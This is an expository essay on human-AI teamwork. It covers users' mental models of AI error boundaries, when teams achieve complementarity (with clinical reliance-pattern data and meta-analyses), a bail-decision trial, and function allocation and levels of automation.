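# Transparency and Users' Mental Models in Human-AI Teamwork

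## What a human-AI team is, and what its members need to know

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that contribute to the same decision or piece of work. A judge who consults a program's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend is part of such a team, as is a loan officer who reads a machine's assessment of an applicant, or a programmer who gives part of a job to an AI system and checks the result. Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people operate machines) have asked how these teams should divide decisions, what the people in them believe about the system, and what the system should show them.

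Some definitions are stricter. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, quote one that requires members to work interdependently towards a common goal, have complementary capabilities, adapt their roles along the way and trust one another. They find it hard to use because it is unclear what sharing a goal with a program would mean, or how to tell a teammate from a tool. The broader definition avoids this problem by counting a program as a team member if its output affects the result.

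### A doctor and a classifier

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of a human-AI team in a hospital. Some patients return within 30 days of being discharged. The doctor can place a patient in a special outpatient programme, but it is costly, so she should keep it for patients who need it. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) uses the patient's record to predict readmission and recommends whether to give the patient a place. The doctor then decides.

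Bansal and colleagues describe the work as a cycle of four steps:

1. A patient's data, *x*, arrive.
2. The classifier suggests an action, *h(x)*, and may be mistaken.
3. The doctor makes a decision, *u*.
4. The outcome brings a reward, *r*, which depends on the decision, on the best action (which nobody could see beforehand) and on costs such as the doctor's time.

The team's performance is the total reward over all patients. A more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily raise that total, since the doctor may follow it on the wrong patients. Step 4 is also less straightforward on a real ward, because when a patient in the programme stays well, the doctor can't tell whether the care worked or the patient never needed it.

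She has difficulty knowing which suggestions to follow. That depends on the classifier's *error boundary*, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Formally, the error boundary is a function *f* : (*x*, *h(x)*) → {T, F} that returns "true" for a patient if the suggestion is the correct action. It differs from the classifier's decision boundary, which separates the patients for whom the classifier recommends a place from the rest, whether or not the recommendations are right.

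The doctor can't look up *f*, so she predicts the system's behavior using a *mental model*, which is her set of beliefs about how the system works and when it succeeds or fails. Bansal and colleagues give a minimal version of the part that concerns errors, *m* : *x′* → {T, F}, which marks the patients on whom she trusts the classifier. Here *x′* stands for the features that the doctor can see, which may differ from those in the classifier's input. A richer model would return a probability, and would also depend on the suggestion itself and the classifier's confidence in it.

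Suppose the classifier is right about everyone except young patients with low blood pressure. One doctor is wary of it for all young patients, so she overrules correct suggestions about those with normal blood pressure. Another has noticed the failures only among young men, so he accepts wrong suggestions about young women with low blood pressure. *Reliance* means acting on a system's output. The first doctor under-relies on the classifier by rejecting correct suggestions, and the second over-relies on it by accepting wrong ones. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases. Bansal and colleagues assume that the doctor either accepts a suggestion or discards it. They acknowledge that advice can also shift a person's judgement part of the way, which is probably closer to how many doctors use it.

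### From psychology to machines

The idea of a mental model is older than the computers people now apply it to. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, credit the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. He proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that a person can anticipate events before choosing an action. His favourite example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears, turned by a crank, that predicts the tides even though it looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea.

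Philip Johnson-Laird's theory began separately, more than 25 years later, as an account of how people understand what they hear and read. He proposed that they build a model of the situation the words describe. The introductory essay *What are mental models?* treats his 1983 book, *Mental Models*, as the turning point. Johnson-Laird argued that people reason by imagining the possibilities and checking what is true in them. Before the book, most cognitive scientists had assumed that people reason by the laws of symbolic logic.

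The psychologist Donald Norman applied the term "mental model" to devices. His 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models* distinguishes the target system, *t*, from two descriptions of it. Designers and teachers invent the conceptual model, *C(t)*, which should be accurate, consistent and complete. Users have a mental model, *M(t)*, in their heads, which is usually none of these. People forget details, confuse similar devices and keep habits they know are superstitious. Norman adds a fourth item, *C(M(t))*, the researcher's reconstruction of what the user believes, which can also be wrong.

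A mental model has to be functional, and its purpose is to let a person anticipate what the system will do. Norman didn't conclude that users need the engineer's knowledge for this. He watched people press a calculator's CLEAR key several times, even on machines that didn't need clearing. The habit took almost no effort and meant they didn't have to remember which calculator they were holding. A similar habit on the ward, such as overruling the classifier for every patient over eighty to be safe, would use up places in the programme.

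Norman later included the designer in his account. In his essay *Design as Communication*, he recalls a triad he first published in 1986: the designer's model, the user's model and, between them, the "system image", which is the product itself and any manuals and help that come with it. The designer is absent when someone uses the product, so the system image has to convey everything the designer wants the user to know. Users may still understand it differently, and the Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* compares it to a text open to interpretation.

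This scheme is harder to apply to AI systems that learn from data. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that older decision-support programs ran on explicit rules that recorded what people in the field already knew. A doctor's knowledge of medicine was therefore a fair guide to how the program worked. The logic of a neural network is opaque, so she has to form a separate set of beliefs about it. Researchers haven't settled how to describe such beliefs. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, complain that their field uses "mental model" interchangeably with related terms such as "folk theory".

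### How it works, and when it fails

Research on human-computer interaction distinguishes a functional mental model, which is knowing what a system is for and how to use it, from a structural one, which is knowing how and why it works. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), a paper on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), discusses this distinction. Knowing the error boundary is closer to the functional kind because it concerns what the system does, but a doctor can know how to operate the classifier without knowing where it goes wrong. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, counts understanding a system's limits and being able to predict its operation as parts of a good mental model.

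Users who know how a system works can sometimes predict when it will fail. A doctor who knows that the classifier uses only the electronic record can infer that it will do badly when the record omits something important. But users often can't make this kind of inference. Bansal and colleagues note that an explanation may describe how a system works without disclosing when it needs human intervention. A doctor can also learn from experience that the classifier fails on a certain kind of patient without knowing why.

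Even a doctor who knows the classifier's error boundary perfectly also needs to know how often she is wrong herself. Suppose the classifier is wrong about three in ten patients with kidney disease. Overriding its advice helps only if she is wrong less often than that. If she is wrong about four in ten, she does better to accept its suggestions, even though she has good reason to doubt them. Holstein and Satzger account for this by proposing that the decision-maker has three mental models. One covers the domain, including how the recorded data relate to real patients. Another covers how the AI system processes information. The third, which they call complementarity-awareness, covers who is better at what, including the doctor's own weaknesses as well as the classifier's. Complementarity means that the team is more accurate than its best member working alone. Their scheme comes from theory,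 and they offer it as propositions for others to test.

*Transparency* is information that a system gives people about its abilities, reasoning, confidence, actions or plans. On the ward it could be a percentage beside each recommendation, a list of the factors that weighed most, or a notice that the classifier has never had data on patients under eighteen. In Norman's terms these are all parts of the system image, but they inform different beliefs. The list of factors helps people understand how the classifier works, while the notice helps them judge when it will fail. Drawing on research on mental models, *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* recommends skipping what people already know and correcting what they have wrong. This is sensible, but designers first have to find out what users misunderstand.

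### Three ways to arrange the work

So far, the doctor has made the decision for every patient, with advice from the classifier. The hospital could choose a different arrangement, and its choice affects who needs to know where the classifier fails.

A team could divide the work in advance, which engineers call *function allocation*. The classifier might decide for all patients who have had a routine operation, while the doctor handles patients with heart failure without seeing recommendations for them. Knowledge of the error boundary then matters most when a manager decides which patients to assign to the classifier and which to the doctor. If the classifier later starts to fail on routine cases, the doctor would have trouble noticing because she no longer sees those patients.

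Under *deferral*, a rule passes some cases from the AI system to a person. For example, the classifier might decide when its confidence is high and send the remaining patients to the doctor. The rule is in effect a guess at the error boundary. It fails when the classifier is wrong with high confidence, because the doctor never sees that patient.

The original arrangement, which Bansal and colleagues call AI-advised human decision making, is the most demanding for the doctor. She has to apply her mental model to every patient, including the easy ones, and catch the errors herself. Holstein and Satzger classify arrangements by whether the team combines the judgements of person and machine or delegates the decision to one of them, and by who has final authority. They concentrate on cases where the person has it, partly because the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight. That authority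 becomes nominal if the doctor accepts every suggestion, because the classifier is then making the decisions.

### A nurse, a consultant and a second system

A real ward has more people. Suppose a nurse talks with patients before they leave and calls them afterwards. A consultant, the senior doctor, is responsible for the ward's budget and readmission figures. The hospital has also bought a second AI system, which recommends when to send patients home.

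The members now have different information. Bansal and colleagues mention that a doctor may know whether a patient takes the prescribed medicines when the electronic record doesn't show it, while the AI system may have the latest results and trends. On the larger ward, the nurse is probably the one who knows about the medicines. If the classifier fails mainly on patients who don't take them, the nurse can see a pattern in its errors. The same errors look random to the doctor, and she could study her own cases for years without finding the pattern, because her *x′* lacks the feature that explains it.

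They also come to believe different things about the classifier. The consultant may have approved it because of its average accuracy. The doctor remembers the patients it got wrong last month, and the nurse mostly hears about it when something has gone badly. Each of them could be reasoning sensibly from what they have seen. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report from the late 1980s, has a section headed "Models of what, held by whom?" The report covers the user, the software engineer and the analysts who study both. On the ward, three people each have a mental model of each of two AI systems, which makes six models, not counting their views of what the others know.

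A *shared mental model* is a set of compatible beliefs among team members about the task, the tools, the roles and each other. These beliefs don't have to be identical. The nurse doesn't need to know the classifier's risk threshold, but the doctor should know to ask the nurse about medicines.

The three also have different responsibilities. The doctor is responsible for the decision about this patient, the nurse for whether the follow-up care happens, and the consultant for what it costs. Giving a patient an unnecessary place in the programme is mainly a problem for the consultant, while sending a patient home without a place they needed is a problem for the doctor and the nurse. So the three could agree completely about how often the classifier is wrong and still disagree about when to follow it, and more information about the classifier wouldn't settle that disagreement.

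The second system may recommend that a patient go home today while the classifier predicts that the same patient will soon return, and somebody has to reconcile the two. Agreement between the systems can also mislead. If both depend on the same record, a gap in it may cause both to make errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two colleagues who examined the patient separately.

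How the members work together determines whether they share this knowledge. Hughes and Habli borrow categories from the psychology of human teams to describe this. Work is "pooled" when members contribute without interacting, "sequential" when one must act before the next can, "reciprocal" when they go back and forth in pairs, and "intensive" when everyone works on the problem at once. Members may communicate through one central member, up and down a hierarchy, or freely with one another. If everything on the ward goes through the doctor, the consultant learns what the nurse has noticed about the classifier only if the doctor passes it on. A joint meeting before each discharge would let the nurse tell the consultant directly, but it would take up everyone's time.

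Researchers have mostly studied teams of one person and one AI system. Hughes and Habli searched for experiments on human-AI teaming published before April 2025 and analysed 53 papers, 34 of which used this pairing. None of the studies combined several people with several AI systems, though three people working with two systems would be ordinary on a hospital ward.

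## When a person and an AI system together beat either one alone

A doctor who uses a classifier's advice may make more accurate decisions than she would alone, but less accurate ones than the classifier would alone. Researchers therefore call the result *augmentation* if the team is more accurate than the person alone, and *complementarity* if it is also more accurate than the AI system alone. Augmentation may be enough for a hospital that can't legally leave the decision to a program. Otherwise, a hospital whose team falls short of complementarity would get more accurate decisions from either the doctor or the classifier alone, whichever is better.

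*Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) identifies two possible sources of a team's extra accuracy. The person and the program may have different information, such as a nurse's knowledge of which patients take their medicines, or they may look at the same record and be good at different parts of it. The paper also distinguishes the potential for complementarity from the part of it that a team realises. A doctor and a classifier that fail on the same patients have no such potential, however accurate they both are. If they fail on different patients, the potential exists, but the team still has to work out which one to trust for each patient.

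### Eight ways a joint decision can turn out

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reduce this problem to counting. They consider yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a lesion. The person answers first, then sees the AI system's answer, then makes a final decision. Each of the three answers is right or wrong, so every case falls into one of eight combinations, which they call reliance patterns. Each pattern is written as three digits, for the person's first answer, the AI system's answer and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The table lists all eight patterns and how often each occurred in two clinical studies.

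| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Spinal X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Everyone was wrong throughout | 82 | 4 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, and the person then found the right answer | 1 | 10 |
| 010 | The person kept a wrong answer against good advice | 238 | 9 |
| 011 | The person accepted good advice | 46 | 38 |
| 100 | The person gave up a right answer for bad advice | 21 | 5 |
| 101 | The person rightly overruled the AI system | 202 | 45 |
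| 110 | Both were right, and the person then switched to a wrong answer | 11 | 16 |
| 111 | Everyone was right throughout | 947 | 161 |

Two conditions on these patterns matter most. Writing Pr(101) for the share of cases that show pattern 101, they are:

- *Human Correction*: Pr(101) > Pr(010). When the final decision sides with the person against the AI system, the person is right more often than not.
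- *Algorithmic Correction*: Pr(011) > Pr(100). When the final decision sides with the AI system against the person's first answer, the AI system is right more often than not.

Both conditions concern the balance of benefit and harm. A doctor who overrules the classifier for a hundred patients and is right about forty of them fails Human Correction because she is wrong about the other sixty. To satisfy it, she has to recognise what the psychologist Paul Meehl, writing in 1954, called "broken leg" cases, the uncommon ones in which a person correctly spots the formula's mistake, without imagining too many that aren't there. Campagner and colleagues connect this skill with how well a person's confidence matches her accuracy. That is close to what Holstein and Satzger call complementarity-awareness, since the doctor has to judge her own reliability as well as the classifier's.

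Campagner and colleagues say that a team has the property of Agreement if, whenever the person and the AI system agree, their shared answer is the final decision. They prove that a team with this property achieves complementarity exactly when both correction conditions hold. This is because such a team can gain or lose accuracy only where its members disagree, and on a yes-or-no question one of them must then be right. If the AI system is the more accurate of the two, Human Correction alone determines whether the team achieves complementarity, because a team that beats the stronger member also beats the weaker one.

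Real people don't always respect Agreement. They sometimes abandon an answer after the AI system has confirmed it. The paper's most general theorem allows for this. Write *d* for Pr(110) − Pr(001), the net damage from rejecting an answer that both had given. A team then achieves complementarity if and only if both of these hold:

Pr(101) − Pr(010) > *d*

Pr(011) − Pr(100) > *d*

The left side of the top line is the net benefit of overruling the AI system, and the left side of the bottom line is the net benefit of switching from one's first answer to the AI system's. So each benefit has to be larger than what the team loses when the person changes an answer that the AI system agreed with.

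The theorem follows from subtraction. The team is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the AI system is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Subtracting the AI system's total probability from the team's cancels the shared patterns and leaves Pr(001) + Pr(101) − Pr(010) − Pr(110), the team's lead over the AI system. The top line of the theorem means that this lead is positive, and the same subtraction with the person's total gives the bottom line. Overall accuracy doesn't appear in the result. Campagner and colleagues also cite a "no free lunch" theorem, by which a combination rule that uses only the members' overall accuracies can't in general produce complementarity.

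### Knees and spines

Campagner and colleagues then apply the conditions to seven clinical studies that had recorded the person's first answer, the AI system's answer and the final decision. In one study, 12 radiologists classified lesions on 120 knee MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI system. Their final decisions were right 77% of the time, compared with 76% for their first answers and 80% for the AI system alone.

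In 284 cases only the AI system was right. The radiologists switched to its answer in 46 of them and kept their own wrong answer in 238. In another 223 cases only the radiologist was right, and the radiologists kept their answer in 202 of them and switched to the wrong one in 21. Algorithmic Correction therefore holds, since switching was right more often than wrong (46 cases against 21), but Human Correction fails, since radiologists who kept their own answer were wrong slightly more often than right (238 against 202).

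The spinal study went much better. Seven orthopaedists looked for fractures on 12 X-ray images with the help of a real AI system. Their first answers were right in 79% of cases, the system's in 78%, and the final decisions in 88%. In the 47 cases where only the system was right, the orthopaedists accepted its answer 38 times. In the 50 where only they were right, they kept their own answer 45 times. Overruling the system was therefore right in 36 more cases than it was wrong, and following it was right in 33 more. However, the orthopaedists also rejected an answer that they and the system had both given in 26 cases, and in 16 of those the answer had been right. The team lost a net six cases this way, far too few to cancel the gains.

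In both the knee and the spinal study, the person, the AI system or both were right in about 95% of cases, so a team that always knew which to believe could have been right that often. The orthopaedists realised far more of this potential because they acted on good advice.

Twelve radiologists reading 120 scans should produce 1,440 decisions, but the table has 1,548. Seven orthopaedists reading 12 images should produce 84, but the table has 288. Campagner and colleagues' description of the studies doesn't explain these differences. The nine-point gain on X-rays is encouraging, but the same seven orthopaedists made all 288 decisions, which therefore carry much less information than 288 independent ones would.

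### Did the strong AI systems wear down the doctors' judgement?

Complementarity appeared in only the three of the seven studies where the doctors were more accurate than the AI system. The AI system was more accurate in the other four, all of which failed Human Correction. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". On their account, people who work with a strong AI system come to rely on it too much and stop intervening to correct its errors.

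If that were what happened, the doctors in the four failed studies should have abandoned many right answers for wrong advice. The published counts can be used to check this. Dividing them gives the two right-hand columns in the table below.

| Study | Person | AI | Team | Kept a wrong answer when only the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when only the person was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
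| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 84% | 9% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 59% | 14% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 63% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 66% | 15% |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 19% | 10% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 66% | 22% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 23% | 36% |

In the failed studies, doctors gave up a right answer in only 9 to 15% of the cases where only they were right, compared with 10 to 36% in the successful studies. But they kept a wrong answer in 59 to 84% of the cases where only the AI system was right. They seem to have ignored good advice, which is under-reliance, whereas the dominance trap involves over-reliance.

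A second check supports the same conclusion. If the doctors had never given up a right answer for bad advice, the teams in the knee, heart and bleeding studies would still have been less accurate than the AI system. Only the small-bowel team would have beaten it, and that team had fallen short by just 21 cases out of 4,480. In the knee study, the radiologists could have beaten the AI system by accepting 47 more of the 238 pieces of good advice they turned down. People who accept more advice will presumably accept more bad advice too. But if the radiologists had followed and resisted advice at the same rates as the colorectal endoscopists, who gave up more than a third of their right answers, the team would still have scored about 85%, compared with the AI system's 80%.

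Campagner and colleagues' test for automation bias supports this reading. They count the bias as absent when people reject wrong advice more often than they accept it, which was the case in all seven studies. The opposite fault, which they call self-anchoring bias, appeared in five, including all four failures.

The fifth, the ulcerative colitis study, suggests a more ordinary explanation of why the strong systems were associated with failure. Its doctors kept their first answers as stubbornly as those in the small-bowel study, but they still achieved a small gain. Their stubbornness did less harm because they were more accurate than the AI system. Only they were right in 635 cases, and only the AI system was right in 519. When the AI system is more accurate, the cases where it alone is right must outnumber those where the person alone is right, so the same habit does more damage even if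 nobody's judgement gets worse.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. First, in all seven studies the doctors had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which may make people reluctant to change their minds. If strong AI systems do make people lazy, the effect is more likely to appear when the advice comes first, or after months of use. Second, the spinal and colorectal studies, the two in which doctors readily took good advice, were also the only two that used a real AI system. The other five simulated one. The simulated advice may have been easier to dismiss, but seven studies are too few to separate that from their other differences.

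### The average result across experiments

The clinical studies fit a pattern already seen in a much larger set of experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together. They registered their method in advance, screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effects.

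They compared results on different scales using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, the teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI system did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So there was a good deal of augmentation but, on average, no complementarity. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) have since called this shortfall the "synergy gap" in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*.

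Results varied enormously around the average, and the kind of task was one of two factors that helped explain why. Teams did worse than their better member when people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), but did better on average when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 effects and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the machine filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

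The other factor was whether the person or the AI system was more accurate alone. Where people were more accurate, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI system was more accurate, the team did worse than the system alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the set shows this pattern across different tasks, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI system with the same accuracy, 73%. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system's help, so they would have done better to accept everything it suggested. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help.

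Vaccaro and colleagues explain the split by proposing that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the advice. This is plausible and fits the purpose of a mental model, since someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding whether the machine has made a mistake. But the arithmetic of the clinical studies would produce some of the same split even if experts and novices judged advice equally well, so we can't tell from the meta-analysis how much of the split comes from better judgement.

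*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the same 74 papers, found that most experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants how each decision had turned out. A person who never finds out when the system was wrong can't learn its error boundary. The studies that did give this feedback came closer to complementarity, although the re-analysis reports this difference as tentative. Vaccaro and colleagues list other limits of their own analysis. They had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI system can't do alone, and laboratory tasks may not resemble the way organisations use AI. Many studies also measured only overall accuracy. In radiology or bail decisions, a few errors do far more harm than the rest, and it may be worth including people to prevent those errors even if they lower the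 average accuracy.

### Later evidence, from generative AI

Most of the systems in that review were older classifiers, and there were signs that results were improving. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI systems, points out that the review found no overall gain or loss when it counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. One could have hoped that generative AI, which writes text and makes images, would produce a gain.

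Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) repeated an earlier review for generative AI, using 1,955 effects from 420 papers, hardly any of which had been in the earlier review. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two members (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second estimate uses only 171 effects from 54 experiments because few researchers had tested the AI system by itself. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, this estimate shrank to −0.20 but stayed clearly negative.

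In the newer analysis, AI systems alone beat people alone by a clear margin on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally well on creation tasks. So the kind of task may matter partly because it determines whether the person or the AI system is stronger. Teams that split the work into separate parts did better on both comparisons, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, since studies that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways.

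AI agents did nearly all the work on this synthesis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full paper, and it found no wrong figures in another 30 papers. Those results are decent, but different models can make the same mistakes, and nobody has done a large independent audit. Perhaps the better reason to take the numbers seriously is that they closely match the 2024 review, which people carried out by hand.

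### A judge with a risk score

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments in which participants knew they were being studied and little depended on their answers. But a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, took place in a working court. After an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a promise to return or to require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

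In such a trial, it is hard to know which decisions were right, because if the judge imposes bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use the randomisation to get around this. Because cases are assigned at random, the groups with and without the recommendation contain, on average, the same share of people who would have reoffended on release. If the judge releases more of those people in one group, he must be imposing bail on correspondingly fewer of them, and the same is true of people who would not have reoffended. The trial therefore shows whether the recommendation changes the number of errors the judge makes, though not the number itself. The tool never decided alone in the trial, so for comparisons with the tool alone, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate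 a range within which the answer must lie.

The judge went against the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually by choosing release when the tool recommended bail. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but didn't make the decisions significantly more accurate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have committed no crime. A large language model in the judge's place would also have done worse.

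In the 2024 review, a person who was better than the machine usually gained from its advice. This judge was better but gained nothing measurable, which shows that being the stronger partner isn't enough. The missing element was what Campagner and colleagues call Algorithmic Correction. The recommendation did change some decisions, but if accuracy stayed the same, the changes for the worse must have roughly cancelled the changes for the better. The analysis uses interim data from one county and a tool far simpler than current AI, so we can't infer much from it about how a judge would do with a better system.

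### Whether stronger AI leaves less to gain

The teams in these experiments did worst where the AI system was best, so complementarity might disappear as AI improves. A team can only beat its AI system on cases that the system gets wrong and the person gets right. If the system is right 80% of the time, the team can improve on it by at most 20 percentage points. If it is right 98% of the time, the limit is two points, and the person has to find those few errors without changing correct answers to wrong ones.

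People also seem to use advice less efficiently as it gets better. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people tried to detect a signal, with and without a diagnostic aid whose reliability differed from group to group. People consistently did worse with the aid than they would have by using it optimally, and the more useful the aid was, the less efficiently they used it. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article that draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues about highly reliable decision aids, gives some reasons. People who carry the responsibility want to contribute, they underestimate the system's accuracy even after seeing the statistics, and they trust human judgement more than a machine's. This is consistent with the stubbornness of the radiologists in the knee study. The article predicts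 that the gap between what teams could achieve and what they do achieve will widen as AI advances.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model with two thresholds for the AI system's capability. Above the lower one, the system's advice does the person more good than harm. Above the upper one, the person misuses the advice so much that the system would do better alone. Complementarity exists only between the two thresholds, which move closer together as the system has more of the person's information. If their information overlaps little, even weak advice helps, and complementarity lasts until the upper threshold. In this model, complementarity is possible even with a strong AI system, but only if the person knows something the system doesn't.

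One argument on the other side is that teams currently waste much of their potential. The knee radiologists and their AI system could have reached 95% together but reached 77%. A gap that size leaves a lot of room to improve through better use of advice before any ceiling matters, and most experiments have given people no chance to learn. The trend over time is also unclear. The estimate for generative AI is lower than the one for older systems (−0.35 against −0.23), but the two intervals overlap widely and the studies cover different tasks. People also tend to give better systems harder work, so AI accuracy on the tasks where teams use it needn't climb towards 100%.

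For a team to do better than either member alone, the person and the AI system need to make different mistakes, which may not happen by default. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how their errors must be related for the team to gain, and finds that current models don't meet this requirement on a range of real forecasting questions. Prompts designed to make the models' errors less like people's had little effect. The paper suggests that developers may have to intervene during training.

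The ceiling argument seems right for a fixed task in which the person and the system have the same information, because once the system is accurate enough, the person can only add mistakes. The argument is much weaker when they have different information. A nurse who knows that a patient has stopped taking his medicines can correct even an excellent classifier, as long as the classifier has no access to that fact and somebody acts on what she knows.

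## Dividing the work before it starts

The nurse's knowledge of a patient's medicines can improve the decision only if someone has arranged for the doctor to ask her. Engineers make such arrangements through function allocation. They list the functions a job requires, compare how well people and machines would perform each one, assign it to one or the other, and then design the displays, staffing and training to fit. People's jobs are therefore designed last and consist of whatever functions were not assigned to machines.

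### Fitts's list

The best-known comparison of human and machine abilities comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It lists what people and the machines of the time each did better.

| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detect faint sights and sounds | Respond quickly, and apply force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognise patterns | Do repetitive, routine work |
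| Improvise and use flexible procedures | Store information briefly, then erase it completely |
| Store a great deal of information for long periods and recall the relevant part | Reason deductively, which includes calculating |
| Reason inductively | Do many things at once |
| Exercise judgement | |

The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider proposed a similar division in 1960. He wanted people to set goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results, while computers did the routine work needed before a decision (Tong, 2026, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*).

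If the ward followed Fitts's list, the classifier would search the record and calculate a risk, and the doctor would use her judgement to decide who gets a place in the outpatient programme. But the list doesn't specify whether the classifier should show her a percentage, recommend a decision, or book the place itself unless she objects. Her job would be very different in each of these arrangements, even though she "exercises judgement" in all of them.

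### Stages and levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work more finely, splitting a task into four stages and letting the designer choose how much to automate at each one. The table applies these stages to the ward.

| Stage | On the ward | Little automation | A lot of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Assembling results and history | Staff look up what they want | A program collects it and puts the important items first |
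| Analysing it | Estimating the risk of readmission | A program plots test results over time | A program calculates a percentage |
| Choosing | Deciding about the place | A program lists the options | A program picks one |
| Acting | Booking the place | Staff make the booking | A program makes it |

The choosing stage has a ten-point scale, which Sheridan had earlier developed with a colleague, Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

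The classifier on the ward gathers and analyses information at a high level of automation, chooses at level 4 and doesn't act at all. Suppose the hospital moves it to level 6, so that it books or refuses a place unless the doctor intervenes within an hour. The classifier is as accurate as before, but its choice now takes effect if the doctor is too busy to respond.

The designer starts with a provisional level of automation for each stage and asks how it would affect people's workload, awareness of what is going on, vigilance and skills. She adjusts the levels, then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a mistake would do, and adjusts them again. The hospital might, for example, let the program book places by itself but require a doctor's approval for every refusal, because refusing a place to someone who needs it does more harm than giving one to someone who doesn't.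 This division is better than Fitts's list could produce, but it works only while there are places to spare.

### Ordinary days and failures

Later stages and higher levels together make up the *degree of automation*. In their 2014 meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments to study the effects of raising it. Performance clearly improved while the automation was working, and people's workload fell, though less consistently. When the automation failed, however, people coped worse if it had been doing more of the work, and they were less aware of the situation. These problems were most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

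On the ward, for example, an AI system can show the doctor that a patient has a 40% risk of readmission, or it can tell her to give the patient a place. The recommendation saves her a step, but she would have thought about the patient during that step.

How much this matters depends on how often the system fails and how bad the failures are. If the classifier works properly for 98 of every 100 patients, further automation does more harm than good only when the extra loss on each of the other two is more than 49 times the gain on each of the 98. The loss could easily be that large if the gain is two minutes of a doctor's time and the loss is a patient going home with untreated heart failure.

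The meta-analysis covers only 18 experiments, and because it summarises effects by their statistical significance, it is a better guide to their direction than to their size. The pattern also may not hold outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of levels of automation may describe operators' behaviour in complex systems poorly, and that the field should study real operating environments instead of constrained, artificial ones. The meta-analysis alone is therefore not a sound basis for choosing a level of automation for a hospital.

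### What automation leaves for people to do

The classic explanation for why people do worse when a highly automated system fails comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Designers who think of operators as unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The operators end up with an arbitrary collection of duties, usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

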